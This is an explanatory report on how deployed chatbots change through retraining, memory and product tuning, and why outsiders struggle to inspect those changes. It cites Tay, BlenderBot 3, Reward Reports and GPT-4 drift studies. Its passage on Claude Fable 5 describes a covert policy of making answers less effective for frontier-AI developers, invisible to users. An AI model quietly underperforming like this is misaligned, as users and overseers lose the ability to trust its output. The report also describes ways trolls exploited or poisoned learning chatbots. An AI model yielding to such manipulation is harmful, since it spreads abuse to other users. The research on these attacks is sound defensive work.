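# Transparency and inspection of chatbots that learn after deployment

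## How a chatbot changes after release, and who can see the change

A learning chatbot is a chatbot whose later behaviour depends on earlier interactions with its users. Most big consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, fit this description. Their developers collect conversations and ratings and train new versions on them, store notes about individual users, and adjust the software around the model. A chatbot does not usually apply what it learns in one user's conversation directly to another's. These changes continue throughout deployment, the period in which the public uses the chatbot, often without a change in the product's name. Published safety tests cover only the system as it was on a particular date. Regulators, researchers and users have a practical interest in knowing whether the chatbot still matches those tests months later, but they often have no way to find out.

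### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Software draws one of these at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Training sets the billions of numbers inside the function, called weights, which determine the model's output. A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version of a model. Because of the random draw, even a single snapshot can answer the same question well one time and badly the next.

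The company that runs a chatbot starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on matters such as tone and limits. Rewriting the prompt changes the chatbot but not the model's weights. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list such a change for 22 January 2026, when the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model in ChatGPT, more conversational.

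The model may also receive text that the user did not write. Some comes from memory, which is stored text about the user that the chatbot reads in later conversations. Some comes from retrieval, in which the software searches documents or the web and gives the results to the model. Safety filters, which engineers call classifiers, then check the material. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs these filters on every request to its Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters check memory, files and search results as well as the latest message, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

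Many products contain several models and a router that chooses among them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's tests and risks, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower one that reasons through harder problems, a router between them, and "mini" versions that take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Fortune (2025) reported during the backlash after GPT-5's launch that many customers thought it was a single model.

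*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights. The system layer includes prompts, filters, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computing the model may use for an answer. The surface layer covers differences between the chat app and the API, the connection through which other companies' software calls a model. A change in any layer can alter what people read. When xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic statements and praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025, the company blamed a code update that had made the model rely too heavily on extremist posts by X users, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

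### Four ways in which users alter later behaviour

Companies change chatbots for many reasons unrelated to users. Users can also influence how a chatbot changes in four ways.

Most people picture a chatbot changing through live weight updates, in which its weights change while it is serving the public. This is a form of continual learning, the usual name for updating a model repeatedly from new experience instead of in separate, tested releases. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, the weights differ from the ones that evaluators tested, even though no one decided to release a new version.

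Batch retraining is slower and more deliberate. The developer stores conversations and ratings, removes some of the personal information, trains a new version, tests it and releases it as a new snapshot. The weights change only when a new snapshot is released. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that if someone who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Such a click is a feedback signal, meaning user behaviour that the developer uses to judge answers. It affects other users when they move to the new snapshot. OpenAI directly credited user feedback for its GPT-5.3 Instant update of March 2026, which was meant to reduce needless caveats and dead ends.

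Memory affects one user at a time and doesn't change the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rightly emphasizes the difference between storing information in memory and changing the weights. Somebody can delete a stored document that contains harmful material, but to remove that material from the weights, the developer would have to selectively modify billions of numbers, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

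The remaining path is product tuning. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions, compares their behaviour, and keeps the version that does better on whatever it is measuring. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at two of its settings, after observing that users preferred faster responses. OpenAI attributes such adjustments to "ongoing experiments" on the balance between quality and speed. It does not describe how it divided people into groups, so calling these A/B tests is an inference, though a reasonable one.

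The GPT-5 router doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. In August 2025, OpenAI described it as "continuously trained on real signals", including when users switched models and how often they preferred one response to another. The router therefore kept learning from users collectively, while the models that wrote the answers could stay frozen. For the user, the effect resembles product tuning, because the same question may go to a different model next month.

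| Way of learning | What changes | For whom | Record it leaves | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live weight update | Weights, during use | Everyone served by that copy of the model | A trail of intermediate weights, if the developer keeps them | Restore older weights; no reliable way to remove a single lesson |
| Batch retraining | Weights, at each release | Everyone moved to the new snapshot | The old and new snapshots; often a release note | Return to the previous snapshot |
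| Memory | Stored text | One user | The text itself | Delete or correct the text |
| Product tuning | Prompt, router, thinking time and other settings | The trial group, then usually everyone | The company's experiment records; sometimes a public note | Restore the former setting |

Undoing a change is cruder than the last column suggests, because returning to an older snapshot discards the improvements along with the fault. A change is also easy to reverse only once somebody has noticed it. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls memories and revised instructions comparatively cheap, inspectable and reversible. That is fair for the team that runs the system, but a customer cannot inspect the revised instructions.

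Most large consumer chatbots have used batch retraining, memory and product tuning together. As far as public documents show, that was still true in late 2026, though the evidence is uneven. The evidence is good for ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed in help pages from the second half of the year that it trains on conversations and that ChatGPT uses memories, and it described the experiments in its February release notes. Anthropic's account of its filters shows that Claude also has memory. But OpenAI's remark about experiments covers only ChatGPT, and any estimate of how often rival companies tune their products in the same way would be a guess.

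Live weight updates remain rare. S&P Global (2026) observed in February that most deployed systems do not update their weights while in use, regardless of what the public believes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* found companies relying on workarounds in place of true continual learning. In late November, Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, still described models as normally trained and then frozen, but pointed to a new research paper in which a model edits its own weights. The nearest commercial example is Cursor, a programming tool rather than a consumer chatbot, which retrains its Composer model on live user interactions and produces a new checkpoint, or snapshot, every five hours. This is very fast batch retraining rather than live updating, but the distinction makes little difference to an outside evaluator when the model changes so often.

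### Being told and being able to check

Transparency is what a company tells others about its system. Inspectability is how far someone can check for themselves what the system does, and why. People often confuse the two, but a company can be transparent about a system without making it inspectable.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it would deliberately make Claude less effective when a user appeared to be working on the development of frontier language models. Silicon Canals quoted the card's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The company was fairly candid about the policy, but a researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether Claude had failed or Anthropic had intervened. After protests, the company apologised and changed the design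 so that a flagged request passes visibly to another model (WinBuzzer, 2026). Users can now inspect at least this part of the process, because Anthropic shows a notice and labels the response with the model that wrote it.

Developers can see far more than anyone else. They hold the weights, prompts, experiment records and stored conversations, although OpenAI lets only authorised staff read the conversations, for set purposes, and logs their access. Developers can also monitor all their users at once. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which no outsider could have noticed from a handful of conversations.

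However, a developer with access to a model can still miss a change. When OpenAI shortened thinking times on 10 January 2026, it also mistakenly shortened them for the Extended setting, which people choose to get longer thinking, and did not restore that setting until 4 February. A developer can also read every weight in a model and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

Outside testers mostly work through the API, where they can often request a dated snapshot by name, but the public uses the app. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven companies that offer both and found that none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using at a given time. None of the nine API providers in their sample reported in its API responses how it routed a request, and outsiders could not inspect the system prompts in production. Sometimes testers cannot call the relevant component through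 the API. In November 2025 Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that this was true of GPT-5.1 Auto, the option that decides whether a prompt needs extended thinking.

Users see an answer, a model name in a menu and whatever labels the company chooses to show. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moved emotional or sensitive messages to a different model, one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. As The Decoder pointed out, it did not do so unprompted. Few people think to ask about a switch they have no reason to suspect. By mid-2026 ChatGPT displayed a trace when a model was thinking at length, but OpenAI cautioned that the trace might not appear if the system had switched automatically and the reasoning was brief. Users do have one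 advantage over a tester, because the conversation took place in their own account, with their own memory and history.

### An answer that nobody can reproduce

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot on Monday whether she can take a second dose of a painkiller two hours after the first. It says yes, which is dangerous advice for that drug, and she sends a screenshot to a researcher. On Thursday the researcher opens the same app, picks the same model name, types the same words and gets a clear warning. The researcher can't tell from these two answers whether the fault was real or whether the company has fixed it.

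The researcher knows the question and the two answers. What produced them depended on a good deal more:

answer ~ P(answer | question, weights, system prompt, memory, filters, route)

The chatbot draws its answer at random from a set of probabilities that depend on every item to the right of the bar, and the researcher has held only one of those items, the question, constant.

The weights may have changed. A model name is often an alias, which stays the same while the snapshot behind it changes. The "Latest" option in ChatGPT's menu worked this way, and in October 2026 OpenAI moved people who had chosen it to GPT-6, according to its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The o4-mini episode is closer to the example, because anyone who got a bad answer from that snapshot and reported it a week later would have sent the tester to a different snapshot.

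Alternatively, the chatbot may have dropped the warning because it had stored a memory that the woman is a nurse and dislikes being lectured. The researcher's account has no such memory. The woman could repeat the question in a Temporary Chat, which in ChatGPT neither uses nor creates memories, but a good answer there would also fit every other explanation.

The company may have edited the system prompt or a filter between Monday and Thursday. Such edits do not always reach every service at once. When Anthropic updated its biology filter for the Fable models on 6 August 2026, the change applied first to its own apps and platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services to follow. Two people who asked the same model the same question that day through different services could have been subject to different filters.

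Routing could also explain the difference. In October 2026 ChatGPT's free users received GPT-5.6 Luna, while paying customers who selected GPT-6 mostly received GPT-6 Sol. If a customer ran out of allowance, another model might take over the conversation. If the woman has a free account and the researcher pays, they may have used different models. Memory and routing can also interact. Anthropic's filters read memory and files, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that "content you didn't type" can trigger a switch. A difference in memory can therefore lead to a difference in routing, and it is not obvious which to call the cause.

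Finally, the chatbot may not have changed at all. If it gives the dangerous answer 2 per cent of the time, a single repetition has a 98 per cent chance of looking fine. The chance that *n* independent repetitions all look fine is 0.98 to the power *n*, so the researcher would need 149 repetitions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Programmers who use an API can often reduce the randomness in its answers by setting the "temperature" to zero or fixing the seed of the random draw. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these controls work only within one snapshot and do not guarantee that the provider is still serving the same snapshot.

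Repeating the question many times has limited value. If the bad answer turns up on the ninetieth attempt, chance could explain Monday's answer, but a different prompt or route on Monday might still have made it far more likely. If it never turns up, the researcher has evidence that Thursday's chatbot seldom makes this mistake with an account like the researcher's, but no evidence about the chatbot the woman used. Separating the explanations would require a log of Monday's conversation that also records the snapshot, prompt, memory, filters and route in force at the time. If such a log exists, the company has it.

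## 2016 to 2023: Chatbots that learned in public, and the documents proposed for them

In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down in less than a day. Microsoft disclosed little about how Tay learned, and outsiders tried to explain its behaviour without its logs. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, later built chatbots that learned from the people who talked to them, and published the methods, many of the conversations and some of the failures. All these systems are primitive by 2026 standards, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing ways of learning.

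### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of a young American woman, on 23 March 2016 and suspended its account within about 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, including some that were racist or sexist or that praised Hitler. Microsoft had invited the public to teach Tay, promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Fortune, 2016). Its description of the bot, as relayed by the blogger Neville Hobson, said the developers had built Tay from filtered public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Neither statement explained how a conversation on Twitter would change what Tay said to the next person.

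Microsoft's explanation of Tay's failure changed over two days. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," the company first said in an emailed statement reproduced in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016). On 24 March a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and attributed the tweets to a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The first statement suggests that Tay had learned the wrong things, while Lee's suggests a security flaw. Both could be true, but Lee did not name the vulnerability.

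Most observers thought users had exploited Tay's "repeat after me" command, which could make it post whatever they wrote next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* gave the example of a user who tried to provoke an antisemitic remark, got a polite refusal, and then used the command. According to a reconstruction of the day on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a thread about Tay opened on the message board 4chan at 11:00, and for the first few hours its members goaded the chatbot more or less at random, without corrupting it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command, which Microsoft had not documented, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

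Outsiders never established whether Microsoft's programmers had written the command into Tay or Tay had learned it. Another blog post, flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, argued that the command was programmed, relying on an analysis by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University. Thomas concluded that Tay used hand-written rules from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library, or from something similar, and that Microsoft had carelessly left this rule in. A later account in the AI Incident Database also treats the command as built in, but Microsoft did not confirm this. A programmed command still seems more likely, because it worked on demand with almost any text, and because, as Fortune pointed out, much older chatbots such as SmarterChild had repeated users' statements by design.

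If a programmer wrote the rule, many of the most notorious tweets involved no learning, and Microsoft could have prevented them by deleting the rule. If Tay had learned to obey the command, Microsoft would have had to find and remove whatever had taught it. It is also possible that the rule was hand-written but Tay stored the repeated text and later used it with other people. That would fit eWeek's description of Tay as parroting users at first and eventually generating charged conversations of its own.

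At least one infamous reply did not depend on the command. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses an exchange in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered "It was made up", followed by a clapping emoji. That sentence could have come from users that day, from the public data Microsoft had collected before launch, or from a stock phrase that happened to fit the form of the question. Telling these explanations apart would require a log showing which rule or stored text produced the reply.

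It is equally unclear whether Microsoft's staff edited Tay's replies while it was running. Abby Ohlheiser raised the possibility in The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) because Tay had given several people almost the same answer, condemning the Gamergate harassment campaign and declaring all genders equal. These answers look scripted, but staff could have written the script before the launch, since Tay had safe, canned responses for some other sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. Microsoft was also deleting the offensive tweets, which was reasonable but removed evidence from public view.

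A week later Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing. It tweeted about drugs, got stuck in a loop telling people "You are too fast, please take a rest", and went offline again. In December 2016 the company released a successor called Zo. The public evidence that Tay copied what users said is much stronger than the evidence that it learned from them, though the usual account, that users corrupted a learning chatbot, may well be true.

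### The self-feeding chatbot

Three years later, *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), a paper by researchers at Stanford University and Facebook, made a chatbot's method of learning fully public. The chatbot, which the paper called "self-feeding", extracted new training examples from its own conversations and learned from them through batch retraining.

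The process has four steps.

1. The developers train the chatbot on conversations between people, so that it can choose a suitable reply. They also train it to estimate, from the conversation so far, how satisfied the other person is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. During a conversation, the chatbot makes this estimate at every turn. If the score is above 0.5, it carries on, and the software stores the user's latest message as an example of a good reply to what came before.
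3. If the score is below 0.5, the chatbot apologises and asks what it should have said instead. The software stores the answer as feedback, and the chatbot asks for a new topic.
4. From time to time the developers retrain the chatbot on everything collected so far. It learns to imitate the stored replies and, as a separate exercise, to predict the feedback.

The chatbot imitates the user's side of a good conversation, not its own. This works for small talk, where both people do much the same thing, but would make less sense for an assistant, whose users give instructions. Hancock and colleagues also tried training the chatbot on its own replies, keeping only those that seemed to satisfy the user. With 20,000 human conversation examples, this lowered its accuracy from 30.3 per cent to 22.7 per cent. Without that selection, accuracy fell to 19.3 per cent.

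Estimating satisfaction was the easy part, because people say things like "What are you talking about?" when a reply makes no sense. After training on only 1,000 rated examples, the estimator caught 84 per cent of the bad turns, and 84 per cent of the turns it flagged were bad. The more obvious method, asking for help whenever the chatbot had low confidence in its reply, caught nearly all the bad turns, but only 39 per cent of the turns it flagged were bad, because confidence can also be low when there are several good answers.

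The main experiments used 131,438 training examples from conversations between people, 60,000 from conversations between people and the chatbot, 60,000 pieces of feedback and the 1,000 satisfaction ratings. In the test, the chatbot had to pick the right reply from 20 candidates, so guessing at random would score 5 per cent.

| Human conversation examples | Accuracy before self-feeding | Accuracy after adding both kinds of new example |
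|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.3% | 39.7% |
| 40,000 | 36.2% | 42.0% |
| 60,000 | 39.1% | 43.3% |
| 131,438 | 44.7% | 46.3% |

Self-feeding therefore helped most when the developers had little other data. With the full set, 120,000 new examples added only 1.6 percentage points, although Hancock and colleagues didn't have to pay anyone to label them individually. About 20,000 pieces of feedback helped as much as 60,000 imitated replies, probably because each piece concerned a mistake the chatbot had just made. Retraining halfway through, so that the second batch of feedback concerned the newer version's mistakes, added another 0.4 points. Even this small gain gives developers a reason to retrain often, which makes the system harder for anyone else to follow.

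Hancock and colleagues deliberately trained the chatbot on feedback that nobody had inspected or cleaned, to show that the process could run without a developer's intervention. This was safe in their setting for two reasons that would not hold on Twitter. The "deployment" took place on a crowdsourcing platform, where paid workers made typing errors and misunderstood the instructions but had little reason to sabotage the chatbot. The chatbot also chose every reply from a fixed list of 127,712 sentences that people had written for the original dataset, so no user could have made it repeat a slogan that wasn't on the list.

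### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Meta tried the idea on the public with BlenderBot 3, which it launched as a free website for adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) described a model with 175 billion weights that could search the internet and store what a user had told it. They called the research continual learning, but they added in a footnote that "the model is not updated online", so BlenderBot, too, would learn by batch retraining.

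Users could give any message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the site asked for a reason, such as that the message was off topic, nonsensical or rude, and the chatbot apologised. Users had to agree to let Meta publish their conversations for research with identifying details removed, but they could untick a box to withhold any particular conversation. They could also click on a message to "look inside" and see whether the chatbot had searched the web, what it had searched for, which passage it had used and what it had stored about them. This let users inspect more than most commercial chatbots later did, but it didn't show why the model had produced a particular answer from that material.

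Shuster and colleagues had Tay in mind and did not rely on users behaving well. BlenderBot used a separate safety filter and a list of forbidden keywords to check both the user's message and its own draft reply, and it changed the subject if either looked unsafe. These measures protected the current conversation, but the larger risk was that hostile users would spoil the data for the next round of training.

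*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reported that the BlenderBot site collected more than 353,000 conversations that users had agreed to share, with over 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Roughly 30 per cent of the users were adversarial, meaning that they were abusive or were trying to trip the chatbot up. This figure depends on a cutoff that the researchers called "relatively arbitrary", which counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety filter had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. In the part of the data they studied closely, which ran to mid-November 2022, paid reviewers judged 2.4 per cent of BlenderBot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.6 per cent in the others. Users were far ruder than the chatbot in both groups.

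Publicity also affected who used the chatbot. Before the launch, Meta had attracted a few users with a small advertising campaign, and they were much less hostile than those who came later. After newspapers and social media took notice, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. A trial with the earlier group would have given a misleading picture of the data that would be used to train the next version.

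### Separating helpers from trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to train a filter that labels messages as safe or unsafe when some of the people supplying the labels are lying. Their central idea is that a troll tends to troll repeatedly, so a suspicious label is stronger evidence of trolling if the same person has given other suspicious labels.

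To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and had it predict the labels in the part it had not seen. Repeating this for each part gave a prediction for every message. The trust score of a message, *f*, is the probability that the model gave to the label the user had chosen. One of their methods then combines the message with its author's record:

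score = α × *f*(this message) + (1 − α) × average *f* of the same user's other messages

The developer chooses α, which sets how much weight the single message gets, and discards messages whose score is too low. A cruder method discards everything from users who disagree with the model too often, then any remaining labels that look wrong.

The researchers tested these methods on small artificial datasets in which half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary training produced a filter with a 31 per cent error rate. The blunter method cut that to 12 per cent, and the weighted score cut it to 15 per cent. Knowing exactly which users were trolls and removing all their messages would have cut it to 8 per cent. When there were no trolls, the two methods did almost no harm.

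Both methods failed against one type of user, the "gaslight" troll, who submits only subtly offensive messages and labels all of them safe. Here ordinary training had a 21 per cent error rate, and the blunter method raised it to 28 per cent. As Ju and colleagues acknowledged, this case resembles a common situation in real deployment. Most people don't rate messages, and if the developer treats unrated messages as acceptable, abusive conversations enter the data as good examples. In a check on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot conversations, looking at users' whole records still improved troll detection. But the test was small, and none of these trolls was trying to get around a filter they knew about.

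### What retraining gained

Xu and colleagues used the collected data to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. They first found that users' clicks were unreliable by themselves. Paid reviewers rated as good 46 per cent of the messages users had marked inappropriate and 53 per cent of those marked nonsensical. Some of this must be honest disagreement about small talk, but it still makes the training data noisy.

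They therefore trained a reward model, which scores answers to guide the chatbot's training. Trained on 94,428 free thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, it agreed with unanimous reviewers 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing unreliable users raised this to 82.0 per cent. Training it instead on 22,928 careful, paid judgements, about a quarter as many, gave 88.8 per cent, and combining the two gave 89.2 per cent.

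The reward model then labelled BlenderBot's old replies as good or bad, including the great majority that nobody had rated. The researchers used ordinary training to make the good replies more probable. For the bad ones, they used a method called Cringe loss, which makes each word of the reply less likely compared with an alternative to which the chatbot gave a fairly high probability. They then generated new replies, labelled those, and trained again.

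In trials on a smaller version with 3 billion weights, the choice of training data made a large difference. The reward model rated 83.3 per cent of the original version's replies as good. Training on everything users had written, including poor messages, lowered this to 79.0 per cent. Using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly raised it to 85.1 per cent, and using the reward model's labels raised it to 90.4 per cent. The last result is partly circular, because the same reward model was used to guide the training and score the replies.

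Xu and colleagues used human reviewers to assess the full-sized model, which makes the result more convincing. The share of replies judged good rose from 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3 to 94.4 per cent after three rounds. The reviewers judged replies in 213 conversations chosen because the preceding messages were safe, so the score reflects favourable conditions. In 957 conversations on the public site, users liked 3.47 per cent of the new version's messages, up from 2.12 per cent, and disliked slightly fewer. They flagged more messages as nonsensical, 0.52 per cent instead of 0.38, although the paid reviewers had found fewer, and with numbers this small the increase may be due to chance.

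The most important result for inspection was that training the small version on the reward model's labels improved its quality score but did not make it safer. In the most hostile test conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. Anyone watching only the approval rate would have seen a clear improvement. Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding examples in which the chatbot steers away from an unsafe subject, and counterexamples that taught it not to do so in harmless conversations. Safe replies then rose to 99.6 per cent, according to their own safety filter, with almost no loss of quality. Commercial developers later ran into a similar conflict when they trained on ratings at a much larger scale.

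Outsiders could check an unusual amount of this because Meta released the code, a training logbook, the smaller BlenderBot 3 models and about 5.9 million messages with their feedback. It offered the largest model to researchers on request. Xu and colleagues remarked that academics had no such access to data from commercial chatbots. The criticism is fair, but BlenderBot was a research demonstration whose users had agreed to publication, whereas a company could not simply publish conversations in which people seek medical or personal advice.

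### Model cards describe one version

Publishing the data lets experts investigate a system, but most people need something shorter. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a brief document that accompanies a trained model. It lists the model's version and date, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data used to train and test it, and the test results, broken down where relevant by groups such as age or sex. It also has space for ethical concerns and other warnings.

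BlenderBot 3 had a model card, but the test results in a model card may no longer apply once the developer retrains the model. The simple remedy is to publish a new card for every version. Companies now do something close to this when they publish system cards, which are much longer, for major releases.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a series of model cards would be inadequate. A card documents the model, but some effects appear only as people use it and as successive updates interact. A card also leaves out why the developers chose the learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would change their minds. Finally, the public may reach a model through an interface that, like an alias, doesn't show which model is behind it.

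The second objection is the strongest. Two cards can show that a chatbot became more agreeable between March and June, but not whether the developer intended the change. A developer could explain this in a model card, so the objection is partly about what people put in the cards. A different document would solve the problem of aliases only if every entry identified the snapshot it applies to.

### Reward Reports

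Gilbert and colleagues proposed an alternative called a Reward Report, a document that the developer revises for as long as the system is in use. They had developed the idea in a white paper earlier that year, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes those that earn a higher score, called the reward, more likely. The report records what the developer is rewarding and why. Gilbert and colleagues meant it for any system that a developer repeatedly adjusts in response to data, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning.

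The proposed report would cover three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is the chatbot's reaction to the current conversation, with its weights fixed. Behaviour feedback is the use of ratings and other data to change the chatbot. Exogenous feedback is a change in the surrounding world that the chatbot helps to cause. For example, press coverage of BlenderBot's launch attracted hostile visitors, who changed the data available for retraining.

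Gilbert's group wrote the paper's chatbot example, which covers BlenderBot 3, from Meta's published documents and with help from the BlenderBot team. The table follows the template's six sections.

| Section | What the developer should record | What the BlenderBot 3 example contains |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, the relevant dates and whom to contact | Meta AI; training began on 15 June 2022; no single contact for feedback |
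| Optimisation intent | The goal, how the developer measures success, what else it watches, and known failures | Keep up a conversation, learn from feedback and stay within safety limits; thumbs and safety filters as measures |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, what explanations they get and how they can object | Users and the general public; the "look inside" feature; no direct way to contest an answer beyond a thumbs-down |
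| Implementation | How the reward, data collection and retraining work | Links to the research papers; no timetable or technical details for retraining; some fields blank |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, how far to trust them, and the required standard | Results from paid reviewers and users, with criticism of both |
| System maintenance | When the developer will revise the report, what would force an early revision, and a change log | No published retraining schedule; no agreed trigger; no updates as of January 2023 |

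The goals were less settled than they appear in the table. Gilbert's group noted that Meta might reorder or reinterpret them after the launch, and that some measures of success were undecided. They also asked how Meta would weigh users' feedback against the labels it had paid for in the original training, and how it would update its troll detection once trolls adapted. Neither answer appears in the published documents. For required standards, the example lists the safety tests that Meta ran but gives no score that BlenderBot had to reach, so an outsider could learn how it performed but not what result would have stopped the launch.

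The evaluation section shows how useful the format can be. In it, Gilbert and colleagues warned that users rated so few messages that the ratings might cover only the very best and very worst, and that BlenderBot could be much worse than they implied. Data that Xu and colleagues published in 2023 supported this warning. Users gave a thumbs-down to about 2.2 per cent of the chatbot's messages, while paid reviewers judged 16.9 per cent of a sample to be bad. For inappropriate messages, the figures were 0.1 and 1.1 per cent.

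The change log is supposed to be the main advance over a model card. Each entry should record when the developer changed the system, what prompted the change and what the developer expected to happen, so that somebody can later compare the expectation with the result. The paper also gives an example log for a hypothetical deployment of a traffic-control system on a Californian motorway. One entry records that the system was planning over too short a stretch of road, and that the developers extended it from 500 to 800 metres after consulting the transport authority. For the real chatbot, there were no changes to log by January 2023. Meta later put BlenderBot 3x on the public site with an improved safety filter, which would have been an obvious first entry.

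The example also had no firm rule for when to revise the report. Gilbert's group suggested that a controversy on the scale of Tay's might prompt a revision or a complete retraining, but Meta's team had not specified this. A scandal is a poor trigger for revision because the report is meant to help people notice problems early.

Gilbert and colleagues do not report that any company had adopted the format. They build the reports through contributions to a public repository, and Meta helped with the BlenderBot example, but that does not mean it adopted the format. A company could keep such a record internally, so a search of published documents would not show how many developers use the idea. The template also has fields for information that a company might prefer to keep private, including what it rewards, which alternatives it rejected and what would make it reconsider. Outsiders can fill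 in some of the fields from research papers, as Gilbert's group did, but they cannot keep a change log for a system whose changes they do not see.

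## 2023 to 2026: Detecting a changed chatbot from outside

An outsider can look for changes in a company's chatbot by asking it the same questions at two different times and comparing the answers. Researchers call a change in how a system answers the same inputs behavioural drift. Since 2023 they have developed this idea into statistical tests, some of which can detect a tiny change to a model for a few dollars a year or less. Most of these tests need API access, and they don't reveal what the company changed.

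### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers put the same questions to both snapshots of each model through OpenAI's API, with the temperature set to 0.1 to limit randomness in the answers. The third version of their paper, from October 2023, covers eight tasks.

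| Task | Questions | What the score counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | 1,000 | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting puzzle about integers | 500 | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answers | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Direct answers | 97.6% to 23.4% | 94.3% to 96.7% |
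| Questions that combine several facts | 7,405 | Exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | 22.8% to 14.0% |
| Writing code | 50 | Programs that ran as given | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| US medical exam | 340 | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.1% | 54.3% to 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact matches | 24.6% to 27.2% | 10.9% to 14.3% |

Neither model got uniformly better or worse. The larger shifts are too big to be random variation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that Chen and colleagues measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent.

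The prime-number test drew most of the attention, and its figures differ between versions of the paper. In the first version, from July 2023, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 labelled 97.6 per cent of them correctly in March and 2.4 per cent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Confino (2023) reported this in Fortune as ChatGPT falling from 98 per cent to 2 per cent on a simple maths problem.

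Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model could score almost 100 per cent on such a test by always answering "yes", and almost zero by always answering "no". They tried 500 composite numbers instead. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper they were criticising showed a loss of capability, because none of the four model versions had been testing for primes. In one transcript, GPT-4 listed all the divisors it needed to try and then declared the number prime without trying them.

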